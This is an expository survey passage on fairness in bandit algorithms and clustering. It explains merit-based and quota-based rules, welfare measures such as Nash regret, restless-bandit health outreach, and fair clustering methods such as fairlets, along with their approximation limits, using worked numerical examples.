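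This smoothness costs the lender a twelfth of its profit, and the loss continues after learning ends. Doubling $L$ cuts the loss to a quarter, because the range of scores in which the lender chooses at random is half as wide and the mistakes in it are on average half as expensive. Xue and colleagues prove that the loss is of order $1/L^2$ in general, once $L$ is large enough.

The two rules can also conflict. If scores above 0.5 are four times as common as scores below it, the best smooth policy gives someone at exactly 0.5 a two-thirds chance of a loan. Someone slightly below 0.5 is then more likely to get a loan than a refusal, which the merit rule forbids because refusing is better for the lender.

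This example also shows why the smooth policy is hard to learn. An ordinary lender needs to know only where the boundary between good and bad loans lies. Under the similarity rule, the lender also has to know how many people are on each side. With several features, these numbers can vary along the boundary, which has $d-1$ dimensions for $d$ features, so the lender has to learn the right chance of lending at every point on it.

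Xue and colleagues prove that regret, measured against the best policy that obeys the similarity rule, is of order

$$\sqrt{T} \;\text{ for } d \le 3, \qquad T^{(d-2)/(d-1)} \;\text{ for } d \ge 4$$

up to logarithms, and that no fair algorithm can do better when distances are sums of differences between features. The $\sqrt{T}$ is the usual cost of learning the rewards. The other term comes from the boundary, where the error after $n$ people shrinks only like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ when $d$ is at least 4. With four features, halving that error takes eight times as much data, and with eleven it takes about 1,000 times as much. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, learning the rewards costs about 1,000, while learning the boundary costs 10,000 with four features and 250,000 with eleven.

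Their simulations fit this explanation. With four features, regret grew like $\sqrt{T}$ when the best chance was 1/2 everywhere along the boundary. When the best chance varied, regret grew roughly like $T^{0.65}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. On US census records reduced to three features, raising $L$ from 0.25 to 4 increased the share of correct income predictions from 74.3% to 76.8%. Extending the method beyond two options is an open problem because every pair of options can have its own boundary.

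### After learning ends

The merit rule doesn't specify how much better an option must be before it can be chosen every time. Suppose two shops give average rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. With $\delta = 0.05$, FairBandits would show them equally often for about 1.3 million rounds, until their confidence intervals separated, and then never show the second shop again. Joseph and colleagues call the rule "weakly meritocratic" and present it as a minimum, because it forbids favouring a worse option but doesn't require favouring a better one. Choosing at random forever satisfies it, and so does always choosing the better option once it is known. Anyone who thinks the second shop deserves nearly half the customers needs a different rule, such as one that makes choices proportional to merit.

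The merit rule may also remove a benefit of UCB, whose preference for uncertain options can help groups that an employer has rarely hired. The rule would allow an applicant with an uncertain score an equal chance of selection, but not a better one. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a UCB method on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. The method more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected and raised the estimated quality of the selection.

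A more serious problem is that the rule treats expected reward as merit. If managers underrate one group's work by a fifth, more data only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong ranking. The rule then forbids the algorithm to favour a better applicant from that group over a worse one with a higher measured reward. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't correct for biased data or past injustice.

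People can also distort the rewards deliberately, for example with fake ratings. Zhang and Wang show that a small amount of manipulation can make their basic algorithm for smooth, non-linear rewards keep favouring one of two equally good arms. Regret barely changes because both arms are optimal, so a platform that monitors only regret would miss the unfairness. Their robust version stays fair, but the platform has to know in advance how much manipulation there will be.

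### Merit relative to one's own group

Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, respond to biased rewards by comparing people only with others in their own group. A candidate from group $a$ with expected reward $r$ has relative rank $F_a(r)$, the share of the group whose expected reward is at most $r$. A fair policy picks the candidate with the highest relative rank. For example, a university might be choosing between a mathematician with more citations than 90% of mathematicians and a biologist with more citations than 60% of biologists. A fair policy picks the mathematician, even if the biologist has five times as many citations.

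Comparing candidates by their rank within their own group removes the effect of any bias that lowers a whole group's rewards without changing the order within it. Suppose two groups each send one candidate per round, and true performance is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both, but the employer records the second group's performance 20% too low. If the employer hires the candidate with the higher recorded performance, the second group gets 40% of the jobs and the average true performance of those hired is 0.66. If it hires by relative rank, each group gets half the jobs and the average is 0.667.

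If the 20% gap is real, relative rank is the wrong choice, but it gives an average performance of 0.60, only slightly below the 0.607 from picking the best candidate. In this example, guessing wrong in either direction lowers the employer's average performance by about 1%, while the second group's share of jobs depends heavily on the guess. That favours relative rank when nobody knows why the groups differ. The argument weakens as the gap widens. If everyone in one group outperforms everyone in the other, relative rank still gives each group half the jobs, and the employer's ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

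The algorithm uses the first half of its records to estimate how features predict reward, and the second half to estimate where each new candidate ranks within their group. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank. It doesn't need a separate exploration phase because, with one independent candidate from each group per round, every group is equally likely to have the top rank. Grazzi and colleagues prove that fairness regret, here the total shortfall in rank, is at most of order $\sqrt{dT}$ plus a term that depends mainly on the number of groups.

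They also simulated hiring with US census data, using predicted income as the reward and ten candidates per round from the six largest ethnic groups. Their method selected about the same percentage of each group's candidates and earned more reward than random choice. Standard methods selected smaller percentages from four of the six groups.

Relative rank can't correct bias within a group, such as the underrating of women in every ethnic group. It also penalises people for having strong peers, which is hard to justify if one group's candidates had to pass a tougher selection before applying. Each round's selection still goes entirely to the candidate with the highest relative rank, however narrow the lead. The proofs assume that candidates' features are independent across groups. Grazzi and colleagues leave to future work a policy that balances relative rank against reward.

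## Fair shares of choices and fair welfare over time in bandits

The merit-ordering rule can send every customer to a slightly better shop. Someone who objects to this may ask that each arm get a guaranteed minimum share of the rounds, or a share in proportion to its merit. Both demands protect the arms, but customers who arrive early may also have a complaint, because they get worse choices while the algorithm is still learning.

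### A guaranteed share at every moment

Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, start from a lawsuit in which the US housing department accused Facebook of discriminating in housing advertisements. If an algorithm learns that men bring in more revenue from an advertisement, it will stop showing the advertisement to women. Men and women are the arms in this example, and a quota for each would ensure that both still see the advertisement.

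Let $r_i$ be the quota for arm $i$, as a fraction of all rounds, and let $N_{i,t}$ be the number of times the algorithm has chosen it by round $t$. For every arm and every round, the rule requires

$$N_{i,t} \ge \lfloor r_i t \rfloor - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of rounds by which an arm may fall behind. Earlier work by Li and colleagues promised the quotas only in the long run and on average, so an arm could wait a long time for its share.

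Before each round, the algorithm, Fair-Learn, computes how far each arm is behind its quota. If any arm is more than $\alpha$ behind, it chooses the one furthest behind. Otherwise it uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose. Suppose shop B has a quota of 30%, $\alpha$ is 0, and the ordinary algorithm always chooses shop A. Then B gets customers 2, 5, 8, 12, 15 and so on, and its total is never less than 30% of the customers so far, rounded down.

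With several arms, many could be due for a pull at once. The guarantee still holds if the quotas add up to less than 1 and each is below $1/(k-1)$ for $k$ arms. At least one arm has always met its quota, so at most $k-1$ are behind, and each falls behind by less than $1/(k-1)$ of a pull per round. Even the last of these is therefore pulled before it is a full pull behind. The guarantee holds for any bandit algorithm and any sequence of rewards.

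Patil and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that meets the quotas. With a standard UCB algorithm underneath, this regret eventually stops growing, because the quotas ensure a steady supply of data on every arm and so leave hardly any need for further exploration.

Ordinary regret keeps growing as long as the quotas apply. In one of their simulations, the best of ten arms has an average reward of 0.8, the others range from 0.78 down to 0.70, and every arm has a 5% quota. Over a million rounds, even a company that knew every arm's average reward would earn 27,000 less than if it always chose the best arm, a loss of about 3%. The theorem caps the loss relative to the best fair policy at about 2.3, but for these arms the cap applies only after roughly six million rounds.

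A quota also doesn't spread an arm's rounds evenly. In another simulation, an arm with a 1% quota got only 9 of the 10,000 rounds between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, where an even spread would give it 100. The algorithm had chosen it often while exploring, and those rounds counted towards the quota. This would not suit a worker who needs a steady income. Patil and colleagues leave even spacing as an open problem, along with quotas of $1/(k-1)$ or more. When they gave three of twelve arms quotas of 30%, Fair-Learn sometimes fell one round further behind than the rule allows.

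### Shares in proportion to merit

Quotas ignore how good the arms are, and somebody has to choose them. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, carry the idea of exposure in proportion to merit over from rankings. If $\mu_a$ is arm $a$'s average reward and $f$ is a function that turns rewards into merit, the fair policy chooses arm $a$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{f(\mu_a)}{\sum_{a'} f(\mu_{a'})}$$

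Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and merit equals average reward. The fair shares are then 51% and 49%, and the policy's average reward is $0.51^2 + 0.49^2 = 0.5002$. This is about 2% lower than the 0.51 from always choosing the better arm. A steeper merit function $f$ moves the policy closer to always choosing that arm. With $f(\mu) = e^{10\mu}$, the shares are 55% and 45%, and with $f(\mu) = e^{100\mu}$ they are 88% and 12%. The choice of $f$ therefore settles most of the moral question of how much to favor the better arm, and the data do not determine that choice.

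Because the algorithm has to learn the rewards, Wang and colleagues track two kinds of regret. Reward regret is the reward lost by comparison with the fair policy. Fairness regret adds up the distance between the algorithm's probabilities $\pi_t$ and the fair ones:

$$FR_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a |\pi^*(a) - \pi_t(a)|$$

If the algorithm chooses the better arm 60% of the time in the example, each round adds $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$ to fairness regret and lowers reward regret by 0.0018, because favouring the better arm earns more than the fair policy. A platform that tracked only reward regret would see this unfairness as an improvement.

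Their optimistic algorithm, FairX-UCB, keeps a confidence interval for each arm's reward. It finds the combination of rewards within these intervals that would earn the fair policy the most, then picks an arm at random, using the fair shares for that combination as probabilities. If both estimates in the example could be off by 0.1, it uses rewards of 0.61 and 0.59, which give shares of 50.8% and 49.2%. Finding the best combination can be a hard optimisation problem when there are many arms. The sampling algorithm, FairX-TS, avoids this problem by randomly drawing a reward for each arm, based on how likely each value is given the data, and using the fair shares for those rewards.

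For $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, and ignoring logarithms, reward regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$ and fairness regret at most of order

$$\frac{L\sqrt{KT}}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest merit an arm can have and $L$ is the steepest slope of the merit function. (For the sampling algorithm, these are averages over the rewards it considers possible at the start.)

Without limits on $L$ and $\gamma$, fairness regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose there are a million rounds and the merit function is so steep that a difference of 0.001 in reward doubles an arm's merit. The fair shares are 50% each if two arms are equal, and 67% and 33% if one is better by 0.001. But after half a million trials of each arm, the typical error in the comparison is about 0.001, which is too large to distinguish the two cases. The same happens if merits can be close to zero, since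 a tiny change can then double a merit. Wang and colleagues prove that in either situation some problem makes every algorithm's fairness regret at least $0.015T$, which is 15,000 over a million rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a biological dataset with 14 categories as arms. After two million rounds, ordinary algorithms had given almost all the exposure to one arm, although another had only slightly lower merit. The fair algorithms came close to the fair shares. They also used click records from a Yahoo news page, with about 4.6 million events a day. Reward regret levelled off quickly, but the fairness results were less clear because the articles' popularity changed over time, which the theory does not allow for. A much simpler method, which just applies the formula to the current estimates, did surprisingly well in both tests. Wang and colleagues suspect it did so because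 a fair policy keeps trying every arm anyway.

### Groups of arms and teams of arms

A platform with thousands of workers can't give each one a useful quota. It could set quotas for groups instead, but then it might always choose the same top worker from each group. In *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits*, Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues (2023) guarantee each group a minimum share of choices at every moment and make each arm's chance of being chosen within its group proportional to its merit. They prove that regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$.

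The combination changes which group is best. Suppose one group has two workers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two workers with rewards of 0.85 each. If merit equals reward, the first group earns $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ on average and the second earns 0.85. Rounds left over after the quotas therefore go to the second group, even though the first has the best worker.

Merit is harder to define if the algorithm chooses a team and sees only the team's total reward. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) adapts the Shapley value from game theory, which measures how much a player adds to a group on average. The adapted version counts only teams of at most $K$ members, because the algorithm can't try larger ones.

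Suppose a firm sends out teams of two from three workers. Ann and Bob each produce 0.6 alone but have the same skill, so together they still produce 0.6. Cat produces 0.4 alone and 1.0 with either of them. Ann and Bob each add 0.45 and Cat adds 0.40, averaged over the possible teams and the orders in which members could join. Cat's fair chance of being on the team is then 62%, compared with 50% under a rule based on what each worker produces alone.

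Sharma and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm has fairness regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$, and that their own method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is then 10,000, compared with 1,000 if it grew as $\sqrt{T}$. The proof compares two cases that differ only in the value of one team, by an amount $\Delta$. Telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials of that team, and each trial adds regret because it departs from the fair policy. An algorithm that doesn't tell them apart incurs regret of about $\Delta$ in every round, or $\Delta T$ in total. If $\Delta = T^{-1/3}$, the regret is about $T^{2/3}$ either way.

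### The people who arrive early

Xue and colleagues point out that minimum shares protect the arms, not the individuals who arrive. A drug trial should protect the patients instead, because drugs have no claim to a share of them. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers each patient's expected benefit. Average regret can be low even if a trial treats its first patients carelessly, because better outcomes for later patients offset theirs in the average.

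They replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, the same Nash welfare that others have used to divide up positions in rankings. If $m_t$ is the expected reward in round $t$, before any random choice or result is known, Nash regret is

$$\mu^* - \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) extends this to a whole family of averages, the power means:

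$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean. As $p$ becomes more negative, the worst-off patients count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off patient counts.

Suppose one drug works for 80% of patients and another for 20%, and a trial has 100 patients. One design tosses a coin to choose the drug for each of the first 20 patients, so each has a 50% chance of success before the toss. Another gives the worse drug to all of the first 10. Both designs then use the better drug for the remaining patients.

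| Average used | Regret with coin tosses for 20 | Regret with the worse drug for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($p=1$) | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Geometric ($p=0$) | 0.072 | 0.104 |
| Harmonic ($p=-1$) | 0.086 | 0.185 |
| Worst-off patient only | 0.300 | 0.600 |

The designs have the same average regret, but the coin tosses do better on all the other measures, and increasingly so as $p$ falls. The coin tosses still leave about ten patients with the worse drug. Those patients may not find the measures reassuring, because they assess the fairness of patients' prospects before the toss rather than of their results.

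Barman and colleagues show that standard UCB has no useful guarantee for Nash regret. For example, the whole product is zero if the first patient is certain to get a drug that never works. Their own algorithm starts by choosing arms at random. It then picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_i \log T}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_i$ the number of trials. Because $\hat\mu_i$ is also under the square root, an arm that has done badly gets only a small bonus for uncertainty. A refined version has Nash regret of order $\sqrt{k\log T/T}$, almost the best possible even for average regret.

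The guarantee is for very long trials, so it does not show that fairness to early patients requires little sacrifice in shorter ones. The random phase of the basic version lasts $16\sqrt{kT\log T/\log k}$ rounds, with one patient per round. With ten drugs and a million patients, that is about 124,000 rounds. With two drugs and 1,000 patients, it is 2,259, so the trial would end before the algorithm began to use what it had learned.

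### The price of stricter fairness

Below $p = 0$, the number of arms starts to matter more. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, write $q = -p$ and prove that the lowest achievable worst-case regret, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on $q$, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}} \;\text{ for } 0 < q \le 1, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{k^q}{T}} \;\text{ for } q > 1$$

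Up to $q = 1$, the harmonic mean, a stricter criterion therefore does not increase regret beyond the usual rate. Above $q = 1$, regret rises quickly. With ten arms and $q = 3$, it is ten times the usual rate, and reaching the same level takes 100 times as many rounds. With 100 arms, it takes 10,000 times as many.

The hard case is a set of $k$ drugs of which only one is effective. The first patient can expect only $1/k$ of the effective drug's benefit, so with ten drugs and $q = 3$, that patient counts 1,000 times as much in the sum as one who gets the effective drug. Learning is also slow at this stage, because a trial is informative only if it includes that drug.

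Earlier algorithms tried all the drugs equally often until they had enough data, which kept every early patient at these poor odds. Their regret was of order $k^{(q+1)/2}/\sqrt{T}$. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-HARE, puts the drugs in a random order and tries the second drug half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. This soon finds a drug that almost certainly does some good, though it may not be the best. From then on, the algorithm treats patients in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which one gets that safe drug and which gets an experimental one, so every patient has an even chance of the safe drug. Once it has enough data on all the drugs, it switches to ordinary UCB.

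Part of the loss comes from ignorance that no design can avoid. If only the worst-off patient counts, regret never shrinks in the hard case, because the first patient's drug has to be a guess. The results also assume that no drug does harm on average. Sarkar and colleagues justify this by saying that trials screen drugs for safety first. That is reasonable for late-stage trials, but it leaves out some cases where early patients most need protection.

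### Exploration that falls on one group

None of these averages depends on who the early or unlucky people are. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) studies whether the presence of a majority can increase a minority's regret during learning. It compares the minority's regret when the algorithm serves only the minority with its regret when the algorithm serves everyone.

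*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) retells an example from that paper, which can be pictured with a navigation app. Most drivers live in A and can take only route 1. The minority live in B, where they can take either route, or in C, where they can take only route 2. If the app serves only the minority, it has more data on route 2, so UCB sends B's drivers along route 1 to learn about it. When A's drivers join, the app has more data on route 1, so UCB sends B's drivers along route 2 instead. If route 2 is slower, the majority's presence makes B's drivers worse off.

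The harm in this example occurs only in the early rounds. In the long run the majority can only help, because A's drivers supply data on route 1 that B's drivers would otherwise have to collect themselves. This makes the harm less of a concern for an app with years of traffic, but not for a trial that ends after a few hundred patients.

*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some subgroups of patients may bear more of the burden of exploration than others, and says the ethics of this are understudied. Exempting a subgroup from exploration would leave doctors knowing less about which treatments work for it, so exemption is not a simple solution.

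### When people change while nobody chooses them

In health outreach, the arms are the people who need help. A programme might send pregnant women automated calls with health advice, and its staff might be able to phone a few of them each week to keep them listening. Each woman may start or stop listening whether or not anyone phones her. Bandits whose arms can change state even when they are not chosen are called restless.

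Bandit policies that maximise total benefit can distribute help very unevenly. According to *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021), the standard method gives all the available help to a small subset of people, while taking turns greatly reduces total benefit. The paper proposes a compromise in which each person has a fixed chance of getting help, which respects a fairness limit and depends on how they respond.

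Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, instead make the chance of a call proportional to merit. They define merit as the long-run share of time a person would spend in a good state if staff always phoned, minus the share if they never did. Suppose a woman who is not listening starts again in a given week with probability 0.6 if phoned and 0.2 if not. When she is listening, she continues with probability 0.9 if phoned and 0.6 if not. In the long run she listens $0.6/(0.6+0.1) = 86\%$ of the time with calls and $0.2/(0.2+0.4) = 33\%$ without, so her merit is 0.52. Someone who listens 95% of the time with calls and 89% without has a merit of 0.06. If these are the only two people, the first gets about 90% of the calls.

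With one call per round, Sood and colleagues prove that fairness regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, where $T$ counts periods during which the policy stays fixed. Several calls per round are harder to handle because a person with very high merit might need a call probability above 1, and a programme that could phone everybody would never collect data on what happens to people without a call.

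This definition of merit sensibly avoids calls to people who don't need them. But a woman whose listening would rise from 10% to 16% also has a merit of 0.06, so she gets no more calls than the one who would rise from 89% to 95%. Anyone who thinks the worse-off woman has the stronger claim needs a rule about outcomes. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) aims for equal outcomes. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) also uses a rule about outcomes. It schedules jobs with deadlines and enforces long-term completion rates for each demographic group. In its simulations, fairness and profit conflicted less as capacity grew.

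*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes SAHELI, a maternal and child health project that used restless bandits from 2020 to 2025. It predicted who would listen to automated health messages and scheduled live calls accordingly. Long-term studies found that the scheduling kept more people engaged with the programme and improved their health behaviour. A fairness rule that moves calls away from the people they would help most reduces these benefits.

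### Where the demands conflict

A quota conflicts with proportional merit whenever it guarantees an arm a larger share of the rounds than it merits. If two arms have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and merit equals reward, the weaker arm merits 10% of the rounds, but a 30% quota guarantees it three times as many.

Both rules conflict with the interests of the people who arrive, because each round given to a worse arm gives somebody a worse result. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, hardly anyone would notice. With the two drugs that work for 80% and 20% of patients, proportional shares would permanently lower the success rate from 80% to 68%. The patients' interests should obviously come first in that case, since only the patients matter. The right choice is much less obvious when a platform assigns tutors to students, because the tutors need work and the students need good teaching.

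Some of the conflict comes only from how an algorithm schedules its choices. If the worse drug had a 30% quota, Fair-Learn would give it to patients 2, 5, 8 and so on with certainty. The ordinary average would be 0.62, but the geometric mean would be only 0.53. Starting the same schedule at a random point would give every patient a 30% chance of the worse drug, which would raise the geometric mean to 0.62 and still meet the quota at every moment. No schedule can remove the remaining gap between 0.62 and 0.80, because the quota itself causes it.

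Most of the algorithms above protect either the arms or the people who arrive, and a guarantee for one side does not extend to the other. A platform that must be fair to both still has to decide how much reward its users should give up for fairness to the arms.

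## Groups mixed in proportion within each cluster

In clustering, independence requires every cluster to contain the groups in roughly their overall proportions. The rule is meant to prevent harm when someone later makes decisions by cluster. If a bank sorts applicants into clusters and treats one as high-risk, a minority concentrated in that cluster will get fewer loans, even if the bank never looks at group membership.

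### Balance and proportional bounds

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, defined the first version of the rule, for two groups they call red and blue. The balance of a cluster with $R$ red and $B$ blue points is

$$\text{balance} = \min\left(\frac{R}{B}, \frac{B}{R}\right)$$

and the balance of a whole clustering is that of its worst cluster. A cluster with 30 red and 20 blue points has a balance of 2/3, and a cluster with only one colour has a balance of 0. If the data contain 60 red and 40 blue points, no clustering can have a balance above 2/3.

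Suppose two red points are at 0 on a line, two blue points are at 10, and the algorithm can use up to two clusters. Ordinary k-median puts a centre at each end, so the total distance from points to their centres is 0. A perfectly balanced clustering has to put one red and one blue point in each cluster, or all four points in one. The total distance is then 20 at best, because each red point shares a centre with a blue point 10 away, and their distances to it add up to at least 10. The price of fairness, which is the ratio of the balanced total to the ordinary one, is therefore infinite.

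The example also shows why fair clustering is hard to compute. If the centres are at 0 and 10, one of the blue points at 10 has to be assigned to the centre at 0. In ordinary clustering, every point goes to the nearest centre, so choosing the centres determines the clusters. Under a balance rule, the algorithm also has to decide which points to assign to each centre.

Balance covers only two groups. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, allow any number, and let the user set a lower bound $\beta_i$ and an upper bound $\alpha_i$ on group $i$'s share of every cluster:

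$$\beta_i \le \frac{\text{members of group } i \text{ in the cluster}}{\text{size of the cluster}} \le \alpha_i$$

Under the bounds used in most of the experiments, a group with 30% of the data must make up between 24% and 37.5% of each cluster. Groups may overlap, which matters because, on real data, balancing the clusters by one attribute, such as sex, could unbalance them by another, such as race.

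The bounds usually need some slack. In *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings*, Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018) point out that 49 red and 51 blue points can't be divided into smaller sets with exactly the same ratio. *Clustering without Over-Representation* (2019) drops the lower bounds and limits only how much of a cluster one group can fill.

### Fairlets

If two clusters each meet a balance target, so does the cluster formed by merging them. Chierichetti and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact by first dividing the points into tiny balanced sets, called fairlets. It picks one point to represent each fairlet, runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives, and assigns every other point to its representative's cluster.

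If there are equal numbers of red and blue points and the target is perfect balance, each fairlet is one red point paired with one blue point. For k-median, the algorithm chooses the pairs that minimize the sum of the distances within pairs. For k-center, it minimizes the longest of these distances.

For a target of 1/2, a fairlet has one point of one colour and one or two of the other. To find good fairlets, Chierichetti and colleagues have each blue point send one or two units and each red point receive one or two. For k-median, they look for the plan that minimises the total distance the units travel. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. The best plan never links two points that are both linked to other points, because removing that link would reduce the total distance and still leave every point linked. The links therefore form small stars, with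 one point in the middle and one or two around it, and each star is a fairlet. For k-center, the algorithm instead forbids links above a certain length and finds the lowest limit at which a plan still exists.

The flow finds good fairlets but not always the best ones. Finding the best ones is NP-hard when the target is 1/t for any whole number t of 3 or more.

For k-center with equal numbers of red and blue points in each cluster, Chierichetti and colleagues state an approximation factor of 3. They argue that no point is further from its representative than the optimal radius, and that clustering the representatives adds at most twice that radius. The first claim is mistaken. Suppose there are two blue points at −1 and red points at 0 and 1. One cluster centred at 0 has a radius of 1, but the red point at 1 has to pair with a blue point 2 away. Points in the same cluster can be twice its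 radius apart, so the argument supports only a factor of 4, which is also the factor they give for unequal numbers.

They tested the method on samples of 600 to 1,000 records from three public datasets. Diabetes patients and US census respondents were to be balanced by gender, and customers of a Portuguese bank by whether they were married, with a target balance of at least 0.5. In four of the six combinations of dataset and objective, ordinary clustering had a balance of 0 once there were enough clusters. With k-median on the bank data, when there were 12 or more clusters, three of them each contained only married or only unmarried customers.

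The fairlet method kept clusters balanced however many there were, but with larger distances between points and their centres than in ordinary clustering. As the number of clusters grew, these distances levelled off near the distances within the fairlets, which extra centres can't shorten. The experiment shows that ordinary clusters are often unbalanced, but not that the imbalance harmed anyone, since no decision depended on the clusters.

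### Limits on approximation

Fairlets are awkward to use with many groups and flexible bounds, because very different sets of points can then count as balanced. Bera and colleagues instead run an ordinary clustering algorithm, keep its centres, and reassign the points so that they are as close to those centres as the bounds allow.

A fair reassignment that keeps distances reasonably small always exists. One such reassignment moves each cluster of the best fair clustering, as a whole, to the existing centre nearest to that cluster's own centre. The merged clusters are still fair. By the triangle inequality, each person's new distance is at most their distance under the ordinary clustering plus twice their distance under the best fair one. If the ordinary algorithm has an approximation factor of $\rho$, the fair version therefore has a factor of $\rho + 2$.

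The algorithm finds the reassignment by first allowing people to be split between clusters and then rounding. If groups don't overlap, rounding can break a bound by up to three people per cluster. On real data with at most ten clusters, the fair clustering's objective value was at most 15% higher than the ordinary one's, so the worst-case factor is much too high an estimate for data like these.

Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, study the fractional version of fair k-means, in which a person may belong 60% to one cluster and 40% to another. Because k-means squares distances, Bera and colleagues' argument gives an approximation factor of about $(1+2)^2 = 9$ when the number of dimensions is fixed. Later work reduced this to about 5. Cheng and colleagues get as close to 3 as desired while meeting every bound on group proportions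 exactly, and they prove a matching lower bound.

They also prove that, even for points on a line, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ordinary k-means in fixed dimension has algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the optimum, so the difficulty comes from the mixing rule. If each person must belong to exactly one cluster, rounding doesn't increase the objective, but it can break the bounds by up to two people per cluster when groups don't overlap.

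*Subexponential Parameterized Approximation for Group-Fair Euclidean k-Center* (Kar, Roy and Sahu, 2026) gives an algorithm for k-center in fixed dimension that comes within any chosen percentage of the best radius if the bounds on each group's share of a cluster can be loosened by a small factor. A factor of 1.1, for example, lowers a minimum of 40% to about 36%. The running time still grows quickly with the number of clusters.

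It is less clear what an algorithm can achieve without breaking the bounds at all, a question that *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes* (2022) raises. For k-median and k-means, it cites constant-factor methods that respect the bounds exactly, but their running time grows faster than exponentially with the number of clusters.

### Repairing an existing clustering

An organisation may already have clusters that it wants to change as little as possible. Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups*, look for the clustering closest to the existing one in which every cluster contains the groups in exactly their overall proportions. They measure closeness by counting the pairs of people who are together in one clustering and apart in the other.

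Suppose one cluster has three red members and one blue, and another has one red and three blue. One repair moves the two surplus reds from the first and the two surplus blues from the second into a new cluster. This separates eight pairs and joins four, so it changes 12 of the 28 pairs.

With two groups of equal size, an algorithm can find the exact closest fair clustering in near-linear time. With three or more groups, the problem is NP-hard even if all are the same size. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm first balances the groups in pairs, then pairs against pairs, and so on. Each round can multiply the error by about three, so the factor is of order 9 for four equal groups and 27 for eight. The guarantee is much weaker for groups of unequal size. *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering* (Chatterjee, 2025) shows that the problem is NP-hard even with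 two groups if their sizes are unequal, and lists overlapping groups as an open problem.

This measure of closeness ignores the distances between people, so the four people in the new cluster above might have nothing in common except that they were surplus.

### Quotas for centres

Another rule, also called fair clustering, fixes how many centres must come from each group but doesn't restrict which points belong to which cluster. It suits cases where the centres summarise the data, such as a few profiles that represent a large population. For the four points on the line, a red centre at 0 and a blue one at 10 meet a quota of one each and leave every point at distance 0 from its centre, although the balance is 0.

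Thejaswi (2026), in *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem*, proves that no polynomial-time algorithm for k-center with such quotas can guarantee an approximation factor below 3 unless P = NP. This holds even when there are only two groups and at least one centre must come from each. An earlier algorithm achieves a factor of 3, so no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on its guarantee in general unless P = NP. For ordinary k-center, the achievable factor is 2.

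The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, in which some points are forbidden as centres but still need to be near one. Thejaswi adds one point very far from all the others. The permitted points form one group, with a quota of $k$ centres. The forbidden points and the new point form the other group, with a quota of one. The distant point has to be its own centre, which uses up the second group's quota, so the remaining $k$ centres must solve the original problem.

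Dickerson and colleagues report that a clustering can meet both centre quotas and the mixing rule at once, but that either one can be incompatible with several distance-based rules.

### How mixing can hurt both groups

In the same critique, Dickerson and colleagues question whether mixing benefits the people in the clusters. They assume that a person's welfare depends on the distance to their centre and on the outcome attached to their cluster, such as the quality of a school. Most fair clustering research constrains the make-up of clusters without measuring either group's welfare.

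Suppose the four points are pupils and the two centres are schools, 10 km apart. Without a fairness rule, every pupil attends the nearest school. A rule requiring mixed schools makes one red and one blue pupil each travel 10 km. If the burden of that journey outweighs the benefit of a mixed school, both groups are worse off on average. Dickerson and colleagues note that race correlates strongly with where people live, so this could easily happen in a real city.

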